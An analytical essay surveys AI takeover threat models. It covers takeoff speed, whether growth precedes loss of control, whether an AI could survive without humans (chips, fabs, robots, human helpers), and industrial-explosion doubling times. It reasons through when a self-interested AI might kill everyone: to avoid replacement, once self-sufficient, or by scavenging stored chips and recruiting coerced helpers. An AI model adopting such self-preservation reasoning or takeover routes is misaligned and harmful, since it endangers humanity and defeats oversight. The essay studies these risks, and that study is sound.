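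According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. At a steady pace, going from 30 to 100 percent would take about two years and seven months. If companies took three years to adopt each new ability, AI able to do every job would exist before automating the first 30 percent had affected the economy.

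How soon growth speeds up also depends on whether AI mainly helps people or works separately. If every improvement in AI makes human workers more productive, growth should rise early. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* expects this effect to be small, because speeding up one part of a job does little when the other parts take as long as before. If persuaded otherwise, the commenter would consider a slow takeoff likely.

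### Which changes AI brings first

Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly compare two events, but AI could change the world in many other ways before either of them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads to rapid self-improvement, and extremely advanced AI arrives in a world much like the present one. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up growth and research in many fields, and people learn by trial and error to manage roughly human-level AI before the intelligence explosion begins. In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does much else.

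The silent intelligence explosion is close to what Yudkowsky expects, and the turbocharged economy resembles Christiano's forecast. The third sequence could support either view. People with much better forecasts and advice might notice a dangerous AI in time and agree on a response. But if the systems they relied on misled them, they could pass the point of no return without growth speeding up at all.

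Forethought considers the silent sequence possible but thinks it gets too much attention. It argues that today's AI already seems close to what some large changes would require, that technologies rarely improve in large jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. If sudden adoption followed a long delay, growth would come late but very fast, and people might have little time between the first clear economic signal and whatever followed it.

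Faster economic growth would not necessarily make people safer. In Forethought's turbocharged economy, society could become richer, better informed about AI and more willing to pay for safety. It could also have mass unemployment, powerful new weapons, and a few extremely wealthy people making important decisions in secret. Christiano's sequence provides more warning than Kokotajlo's, but governments might be less able to use it.

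Forethought also points out that people can influence whether growth or takeover comes first. They could speed up the adoption of AI in uses that contribute little to self-improvement, for example, or invest in tools that help governments forecast and negotiate. If such efforts worked, growth might come first as a result.

### How quickly institutions change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. It rejects the common picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than progress in AI itself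 will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but a clinical trial takes years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues also want to know how trials could become faster. People can therefore shorten these delays, but only by changing institutions as well as technology.

If they are right, faster growth will take a long time to appear, which supports Kokotajlo's premise that the delay could be long. But people would not necessarily lose control first, because an AI that sought power through governments would face the same committees, rivals and habits that hold up a new medicine. Institutions could delay both faster growth and the loss of control, and which came first would depend on which they delayed more.

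Regulation and institutional caution would probably delay some harmful uses of AI much less than useful ones. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but someone attacking a computer network doesn't. An AI trying to delay a safety rule may need nothing more than ordinary bureaucratic slowness, though to gain command of an army it would have to change how a very cautious organization works. Kapoor and colleagues favour protecting society in many ways instead of relying only on making AI models safe, and they consider resilience the most neglected part of that effort. More resilient institutions would make loss of control take longer without requiring slower growth.

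Kapoor and colleagues also have evidence against a sudden takeoff in the near future. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks that are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. An intelligence explosion would probably require AI to do such work well, although AI could still speed up the parts of research that are easy to check.

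### What 2025 and 2026 do to each side

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 3.1 percent since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Using mostly data up to June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board found that companies were adopting AI rapidly but that most still used it little or not at all (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). AI's effect on productivity appeared small, and a recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI.

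Some of what Christiano predicted in 2021 has nevertheless happened. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres and higher prices for memory chips and other inputs. The companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. These changes are what we would expect early in Christiano's sequence, but they are also compatible with Kokotajlo's, because investment in computing makes AI more capable whether or not other industries ever learn to use it.

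Christiano's view is harder to reconcile with short AI timelines. Even if growth jumped to 19 percent at the start of 2027, the four-year doubling that his test requires would not be complete until 2031. Anyone who expects AI to be able to take over the world before then cannot also expect that doubling to come first. In 2021, Christiano said that he would not have much confidence in his forecast if AI transformed the world as early as 2025, because important assumptions behind it would have failed.

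The gap between AI's abilities and economic output makes Kokotajlo's premise about delays more plausible. If OpenAI's Critical rating for cyberattacks is right, at least one dangerous ability has arrived before any acceleration in growth. But an AI that can break into well-defended computers may still be unable to hold power afterwards, and AI's poor results on open-ended work suggest it lacks the planning and judgment to do so. If growth is slow mainly because AI cannot yet do most jobs well, the delay in adopting it may be short, and the same weaknesses may keep it from taking control.

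Christiano later proposed using AI companies' revenue as evidence. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He supposed that someone who expected a fast takeoff would predict a peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out four of those steps, so that person would give revenue a one-third chance of passing this level, while someone who expected a slow takeoff would predict that it will. Passing it would therefore triple the odds of slow takeoff relative to fast, and someone who began at even odds would then give slow takeoff a 75 percent chance.

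The calculation depends heavily on the assumed range. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could have predicted that weaker AI would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, since the translation industry alone is worth tens of billions. So revenue of $100 billion should not change that person's odds much. Revenue of $10 trillion with no AI yet able to take over would be much harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff.

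Other observations could separate the two views earlier.

| What to watch | Growth probably comes first if | People could lose control first if |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between a new ability and higher output | It shrinks from years to months as AI improves | It stays at several years while AI improves quickly |
| Cost of the most capable AI | Companies can soon afford it for ordinary work | Only governments and AI developers can afford it |
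| Access to the most capable AI | Developers sell it soon after training it | Developers or governments keep it for themselves |
| Order in which AI gains abilities | It does most jobs well before it can plan and hide for long periods | It can plan, persuade and hide while still failing at many jobs |
| Progress in AI research | AI adds gradually to what researchers can do | AI contributes little to open-ended research, then quickly takes it over |

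Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a considerably better measure than GWP, because investors try to anticipate profits that have not yet appeared in output. A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested watching forecasting platforms for the same reason. Both would respond sooner than growth statistics, but investors also make mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had risen sharply in value without much effect on housing or steel production. Share prices also depend on the profits investors expect from a company's AI, so they could rise even if that AI secretly planned to take control.

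## Whether AI could survive without the people who maintain it

An AI that took control while the economy still resembled today's would depend on people to run its power stations and make its chips. If it then killed everyone, it would soon stop running. Several researchers therefore think that human extinction, unlike takeover, would require AI that can survive without people.

In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines could not exist without them (quoted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*).

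In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and supporting physical infrastructure that together could keep multiplying indefinitely without people. Cotra compares this to a definition of AGI from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In Buterin's test, as Coinlive reports it, all humans vanish and the AI gets robot bodies. It counts as AGI if it can then carry on civilization by itself.

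Buterin's test assumes the AI already has robots, so it measures only ability. Cotra's definition also depends on how widely people have deployed the AI, which she considers an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, and AI companies to take over slower parts of the supply chain if they have to. Anyone who expects a long gap between ability and self-sufficiency therefore disagrees with her about what will happen.

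### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Robots would have to repair power stations and transmission lines, deliver fuel, and maintain the data centres' buildings and cooling systems. Chips would fail more slowly. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years.

Making new chips would be much harder than powering the old ones. Besides mining quartz and turning it into silicon wafers, the AI would have to run extremely complicated factories called fabs. According to the consulting firm McKinsey, a single advanced fab that processes 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs about 2,050 to 2,550 engineers and technicians. The most advanced fabs need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng's *The Silicon Leash*.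 An AI without people would eventually have to replace those machines too. The robots doing this work would also need motors, batteries and repairs.

The AI population would also have to grow. Cotra suggests that it could begin by training smaller models to imitate the larger ones, or by making its code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After exhausting these improvements, it would need more chips, buildings and power. Over a long enough period, it would also need new science to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

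Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency requires more than an AI would need to outlive humanity. An AI that kept running for a century after the last human died and then failed would have outlived humanity without meeting that definition.

An AI might also start with much less than a working chip industry. If everyone died, it would still have the world's chips, solar panels and spare parts. Suppose chips last six years in use, and the AI runs a tenth of them at a time while storing the rest somewhere cool and dry. The stock would last about 60 years, provided the stored chips did not deteriorate. Solar panels can work for decades without a grid. A modest number of robots might therefore scavenge parts, build more robots and spend decades learning to make chips.

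If that plan would work, the AI is already self-sufficient under Cotra's definition, even if nobody has automated the chip industry. The plan would be risky, because a few early accidents could leave the AI without any working robots. But if it is feasible, an AI could reach the threshold with far less visible machinery than a fully automated economy would have.

### Why extinction might require self-sufficiency

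The argument from the AI's own survival has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI runs on power stations, chips and buildings that fail unless someone maintains and replaces them.
2. Until AI is self-sufficient, people do some of that work and machines cannot take it over in time.
3. If everyone died before then, the AI would therefore stop running.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
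5. So an AI with long-term goals would not kill everyone until it was self-sufficient.

The physical premises are hard to dispute, and the second is close to true by definition. But the conclusion is about what the AI would choose to do, so the argument also depends on its assumptions about the AI's goals and beliefs. AI Impacts states the argument bluntly: "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI).

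One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out how to run the supply chain after everyone had died. AI Impacts replies that the AI could not be confident of this without practising. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its goals. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overstated the difficulties because it lacked a serious attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. The post overlooks scavenging, for example, which is a partial solution.

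The argument also fails for an AI that does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. That makes such an attack less likely but does not rule it out, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide.

Even an AI that wants to survive might kill everyone before it could reliably survive without them. Suppose an AI expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, and thinks this leaves it a 1 percent chance of getting what it wants. If it puts its chance of surviving without people at 5 percent, killing everyone would look like the better option. An AI might also overestimate its own skills and wrongly believe that it could survive without people, in which case its dependence on them would not restrain it.

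RAND's reason for a similar requirement is that someone would have to pursue the survivors. This still applies to an AI indifferent to its own survival, but only until the last survivors are dead, so stored supplies might be enough to keep the AI running. Some methods might not require pursuit, such as releasing the potent greenhouse gases described in Vermeer's Scientific American article. Human employees could run the chemical plants without knowing what the gases were for. The requirement therefore depends on both the AI's aims and its method.

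| | Survivors remain unless the AI pursues them | Everyone dies without further action |
|---|---|---|
| The AI means to outlast people | It needs to be self-sufficient | It needs to be self-sufficient |
| The AI does not care whether it survives | It needs enough supplies to finish | It does not need to survive the collapse |

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* points out that remote communities would face the side effects of an AI's actions even if the AI ignored them. If those side effects came from an expanding industry, machines would have to keep that industry running after most people had died, so the AI would probably be self-sufficient already.

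Lo and Zhao turn Butler's idea into a mathematical model, in which AI systems that cannot restore themselves after a failure rely on people to do it. If AI harms people and the human population falls, people can restore fewer systems. The AI population and the harm it causes then shrink too, so under the model's assumptions these systems cannot drive the human population to zero, though systems that can restore themselves can.

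This is reassuring about a slow decline caused by a growing AI population, but less so about a deliberate attack. The model assumes that harm rises and falls with the amount of AI relative to people, whereas an engineered disease would keep spreading after the AI that released it had failed. Lo and Zhao also find that AI's dependence on people favours helpful AI only if people direct their support towards the systems that benefit them.

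### Why takeover does not require it

If an AI took over but left people alive, they would still be available to work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three outcomes. Without robots, an AI could either kill everyone and itself or rule over people. It would need an independent robotic infrastructure only to rule a world without people.

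The AI could build that infrastructure after taking control. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI to use human infrastructure for as long as it needs to, as they explain in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology.

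Cotra thinks this stage could be short. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that AI would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Such an AI could have people build robots for it, and within a year or two it might be able to make its own chips and factories without human help. She expected it to do this whether or not people were still in control, because automating physical work would be useful either way. We therefore might not be able to tell from the new factories whether the world was about to become very rich or people had already lost control.

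### How soon AI could become self-sufficient

In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

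Lee's main reason is that physical technologies spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought the robots were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee did not think they needed any major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis work, but they will also take years to spread. Once a prototype humanoid robot has all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of robots that are affordable and easy to repair.

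Cotra replied that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands. The robots are not very useful yet, and she suspects that the main problem is their software. If she is right, better AI could make robots useful soon after it arrived, including many that already existed. If the problem is the hardware, the period of rapid growth cannot begin until engineers have designed better bodies. How fast factories could then produce them is a further question, which Denain and Rivière (2026) examine in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

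### Hands and repairs

Lee thinks robots lag furthest behind humans in the use of their hands. Picking up a fragile object takes the right amount of force, which people judge by touch. A human hand has about 17,000 light-touch receptors, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks (Fortune, 2025).

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the industry is training its robots on the wrong data. Companies such as Tesla and Figure record videos of people using their hands and train robots to copy the movements, but the videos do not record force or touch. Brooks cites a colleague's estimate that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. Most working robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups, because nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Brooks calls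 the belief that humanoids will match human workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has long experience in the field, but also a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Robots may not need humanlike hands, however. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the counterargument that a robot could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar. Lee agreed that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. Cotra asked whether $100 million would buy an excellent robotic hand. If so, robotic hands are poor today because good ones are not yet profitable, and that could change quickly.

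Lee's other concern about hardware is durability. People can work for decades and heal from minor injuries, but a robot might work for a week before a motor in its elbow wore out. Suppose each robot works for *T* days between breakdowns, and each repair takes *R* days of robot labour, including making the parts. The robots then spend a share *R*/*T* of their working time on repairs. If they break down every 7 days and a repair takes 1 day, they spend 14 percent of their time repairing one another. If a repair takes 7 days instead, they can do nothing else, and if it takes longer, the number of working robots shrinks.

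A robot that broke down every week would probably fail commercially, but an AI trying to survive would not need to make a profit. Lee himself said that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could manage with robots that broke down weekly. His objection better explains why companies might never build the millions of robots an AI would need.

### Tacit knowledge in chip making

Even an AI with excellent robots might not know how to run a fab. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Much of what chip makers know is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. The Georgetown think tank CSET also argues, in *Reshoring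 Chipmaking Capacity Requires High Skilled Foreign Talent*, that experienced workers pass on this knowledge best through on-the-job training and mentorship.

The American factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, are a test of how well chipmaking knowledge can be transferred to another country. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that TSMC took four years to get a factory it founded in Washington State in 1996 running normally. Its new factory in Arizona did much better. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's Arizona operation said that the proportion of working chips there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

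The Arizona result is weaker evidence against Lee than it looks. TSMC perfected the process in Taiwan for more than two years before moving it, and the first chips made in Arizona were small, which makes them easier to produce without defects. TSMC also brought its long-standing construction contractors from Taiwan. The fab therefore shows that an experienced company can move its knowledge to another country, while Lee's example removes everyone who has that knowledge. Fabs also depend heavily on their suppliers. In Arizona, a fault at an outside gas plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

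Cotra replied that companies could train AI on experts' tacit knowledge while the experts were still alive, because automating their work would be profitable. Cotra also suggested that AI might become such a good learner that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Some of this transfer may already be under way. The newsletter TechSoda describes an 800-page handbook in which more than 100 experts write down the "tribal knowledge" that keeps fabs running safely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that senior professionals have good reason to turn their tacit knowledge into training data, even though that data trains their replacements. If so, an AI could learn a lot about chip making without raising suspicion, because the companies using it would be paying for that training.

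Lee doubted that automating fabs would be hugely profitable, because it would save the wages of a few thousand workers but might not make a fab run much faster. Cotra expected the profit to come from building more fabs. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people makes it harder to expand in places such as the United States.

Cotra's trial-and-error reply also depends on how much time the AI would have. If the AI kept all its chips running, it would have five to seven years to restart production before most of them wore out. If it stored most of them, it might have several decades, which could be enough even if Lee is right about how long a restart would take.

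### The last 1 percent of the work

Lee expects automation to stop just short of replacing people. Specialized machines are cheaper and more durable than humanoids, so a factory will usually buy a machine that does 95 to 99 percent of a job and employ a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, has said that when a machine breaks at 1 a.m. in Taiwan, people have it working again soon after 2 a.m., according to Industry Today's *TSMC’s Arizona Lesson for Manufacturers*.

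The remaining work is also scattered around the world. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. Other people climb telephone poles or work in crawl spaces. Suppose making chips takes 1,000 essential tasks and machines can do 990 of them. The industry can run at full speed while people do the other ten, but without them it produces nothing unless the AI finds a way around all ten.

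Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will do the leftover tasks. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects robots to learn physical tasks in the same way once developers train them on a broad enough range. Collier had pointed out that companies would have less incentive to automate obscure parts of the supply chain one by one. General-purpose robots would remove much of that problem, because companies wouldn't have to develop a new machine for each part of the chain.

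Lee therefore looks mainly to humanoid robots for signs of whether AI will still need people. If robotics advances quickly but companies still buy few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would also count specialized machines, as long as they took over a growing share of the work of producing AI. She also thinks AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee considers it plausible that this would take decades.

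### How many people AI still needs

The number of people AI needs could become dangerously small well before AI is self-sufficient and needs nobody. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could meet its needs with a small group of people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

If one person in a million were willing to help an AI against the rest of humanity, the AI would have about 8,200 helpers. To have 10 million, it would need about one person in 820. The helpers' skills also matter. Thousands of unskilled workers would be easy to replace if the AI could watch through cameras on workers' heads and instruct them through earpieces. A thousand particular engineers would be much harder to recruit, and they could agree to stop work together more easily than 10 million strangers could.

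Lee thinks AI could run a society of people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace the people. He doubts a few thousand people would be enough, because the remaining tasks are so varied and widely spread. He suggests tens of millions, but says he does not know the exact number.

Other writers have estimated how many people it would take to maintain all of modern civilization. In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed between 100 million and 1 billion (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). One reason for the high minimum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that even a speciality of only 500 workers must train about 20 new ones a year. Quiggin (2025) estimates about 600 million in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*. These estimates should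 be higher than Cotra's because they include goods and services that an AI could do without. But an AI that relied on human workers for long would also have to keep them fed and train their successors.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) measures how much an AI would lose by getting rid of people, using *θ*, the share of its full productivity that it would keep without human support. An AI that cared nothing for people would give up at most a share 1 − *θ* of the world's resources to keep them working, because beyond that it would do better alone. Suppose people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Their labour can then secure that standard of living only while *θ* is below 0.75, assuming they have no other way to make the AI worse off. If the AI is a strong bargainer, people could fall below that standard at a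 lower *θ*.

By this measure, an AI could be able to survive without people and still have good reason to keep them alive. If *θ* were 0.3, killing everyone would reduce its productivity by 70 percent. An AI that wanted to produce as much as possible might therefore wait to kill people until they contributed much less.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides this progression into three milestones for any industry. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it, but that the production of AI, which includes chips, fabs and power stations, would get there later.

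AI could survive without people even if machines made far fewer chips than are made today. Epoch AI estimates that the world made AI chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s in 2025. If machines working alone made only 1 percent as many, they would produce the equivalent of about 130,000 a year. With a working life of six years, those chips would sustain a stock of about 800,000, or 4 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. AI would run on a drastically smaller scale but need not disappear, provided the machines could also replace the fabs and power stations.

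Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, recording what people do at each stage and what machines do, and then to track how the number of essential people changes. The US input-output tables that Binder used to study industrial growth could provide a first estimate. Let *d* list what AI needs from each industry in a year, let *A* record what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, and let *w* give the number of workers per dollar of output. The number of workers who support AI, including suppliers and their suppliers, is

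*w* (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *d*,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

Counting the people who now do the work AI depends on would not show how many of them it could not do without. Salespeople and accountants could stop work for years without shutting down a data centre, while the loss of a few dozen specialists at one supplier might stop chip production everywhere. A useful study would need to examine each plant to find out which jobs machines could take over, how quickly, and how long stocks would last in the meantime. It would also have to cover more than one country, since most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

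Nobody seems to have published such a map as of late 2026, though parts of it exist. McKinsey's staffing figures cover a typical fab, and Patel and colleagues trace many of the suppliers to TSMC's Arizona plant. Saville (2026) follows the supply chain of AI data centres back to computer-controlled machine tools and finds a shortage of people to operate them. The shortage gives companies a reason to automate the work, so the number of people AI needs could fall without anyone having counted them.

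## How much self-reproducing industry would be needed, and how fast it could grow

If the machines that sustained an AI without people could build replacements faster than they wore out, their numbers could grow without new human workers. Researchers call rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion.

How much self-reproducing industry an AI would need depends on what it was trying to do. It could cause an epidemic or gain control through politics without any. To outlast humanity, it would need every industry that keeps it running, though each could be small. To defeat the world's armies, it would need far more industry, because it would have to outproduce them. The speed of growth matters because, as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out, many routes to AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure that AI controls.

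### From directed workers to automated factories

In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin after an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and recordings of how people do it are expensive to collect. Robots also take much longer to copy than software, and making millions of even a perfect humanoid would take years.

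At first, people would do the physical work under AI direction, while other AI systems reorganized whole factories. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers by a threefold gain from better management, then doubles the result because office workers might move into manual jobs. This gives a twelvefold increase in physical output, which Forethought rounds to tenfold.

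A tenfold increase in output seems optimistic. More of the world's workers do manual jobs than office jobs, so moving office workers into manual jobs would not double the manual workforce. Factories would also need much more steel and electricity to produce ten times as many goods, and better advice would not add turbines to a power station. Whatever its size, this gain could happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

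Robots would then gradually replace the workers. Factories could reproduce as a group by making parts for machines that make other machines, so no single robot would have to build a copy of itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid because most equipment is designed for human hands, but other shapes would be more efficient once factories no longer had to accommodate people.

The last stage in this account is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can reproduce quickly. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't have to produce everything in a modern economy as they multiply.

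Growth could also accelerate before nanotechnology, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, and the next three a quarter of a year each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in 5.25 years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If the pattern continued, the number would become infinite within six years, so a shortage of energy or materials would have to slow growth before then.

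### Two estimates of the first doubling time

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. It might double much faster if robots built more robots, and Forethought estimates how much faster in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology but plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One estimate calculates industry's doubling time by dividing the value of its capital by its yearly output. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion worth of new factories a year would duplicate itself in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, the article gives $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of output, for a doubling time of about two years.

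Both of the article's figures must be in trillions of dollars, not billions. US manufacturing output that year was $2.67 trillion, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*. If manufacturers had only $5.4 billion of capital, they would have produced goods worth that much in less than a day. Hotels and other accommodation alone had $579 billion of buildings and equipment, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private business equipment at $8.6 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is plausible for manufacturing. The error does not change the doubling time, because it is the same in both figures.

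Forethought then adjusts the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and rushing them costs extra. The calculation also leaves out the cost of labour, which the article puts at very roughly half of the total. This is a little high but reasonable, since FRED's *Wages and salaries* gives manufacturing wages of $1.02 trillion in 2022, or 38 percent of output, excluding benefits. But robots would probably cost less than people, and automated factories could run day and night. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

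Simple division leaves out compounding, since a factory finished in January can help build another in June. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time before any of these adjustments would be ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.67, or 1.4 years. Simple division also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital needed replacing each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years, so the two omissions nearly cancel.

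The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over many years. If the cost is normally spread over ten years but the number of robots must double in two, each robot's price has to cover five times as much of it. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory costs, the robot would then cost $500,000, and it would earn $480,000 in two years. Doubling much faster would be hard, because five-month doublings would also require builders to finish new factories in weeks. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. If half the cost of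 making a robot is now human mental work that AI could do almost for free, the estimate falls back to about a year or less.

Forethought gives this second method less weight. Its main text gives a final estimate of roughly a year, but the appendix with the calculations ends with "a few years". The longer figure fits past experience better, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each took about two years to double when demand was high.

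### What every industry needs from the others

A factory cannot reproduce by itself. It needs steel, electricity and machine tools, and the industries that supply them need factories too. Binder accounts for these connections with the US input-output tables, which show what industries buy from one another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns their answers into tables. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The latest full set covers 2017.

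Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let *x* list the yearly output of each industry. For every dollar of output, the matrix *A* records the goods that an industry uses up, *D* the worn-out equipment that it must replace, and *B* the equipment and buildings that it must have. If the economy grows at a rate *g* and people consume nothing, then

*x* = *A x* + *D x* + *g B x*.

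Everything the economy makes becomes an input, replaces something worn out or adds new capacity. John von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that allows the largest growth rate, *g*. In a hypothetical economy with one industry, each dollar of yearly output might use up 50 cents of inputs, wear out 5 cents of equipment and require 80 cents of capital. The growth rate is then (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 0.56 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.56, or 1.2 years.

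Binder gets the same doubling time of 1.2 years from the 2017 tables after replacing workers with robots and computers. The table shows how this changes as he adds further costs, with each row including everything above it. Round-the-clock operation still allows time for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Present working hours | Round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
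| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The headline figure of roughly a year therefore depends on reinvesting nearly all output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories are useless without workers. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high once robots can staff the factories. An AI that had taken control would have even less reason to spend output on people.

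Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5 percent. Machinery's share rises from 1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction's from 5 to 20 percent. A mass-produced robot, which Binder assumes costs $30,000, would pay for itself in about six weeks if it replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock. The whole economy takes much longer to double, about a year, because it must also double its power stations, factories and machine tools.

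Binder's tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show that making both robots and chips ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at present working hours. Growth would still be very fast, but the cost of replacing people clearly matters. This seems to contradict Binder's statement in August that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth.

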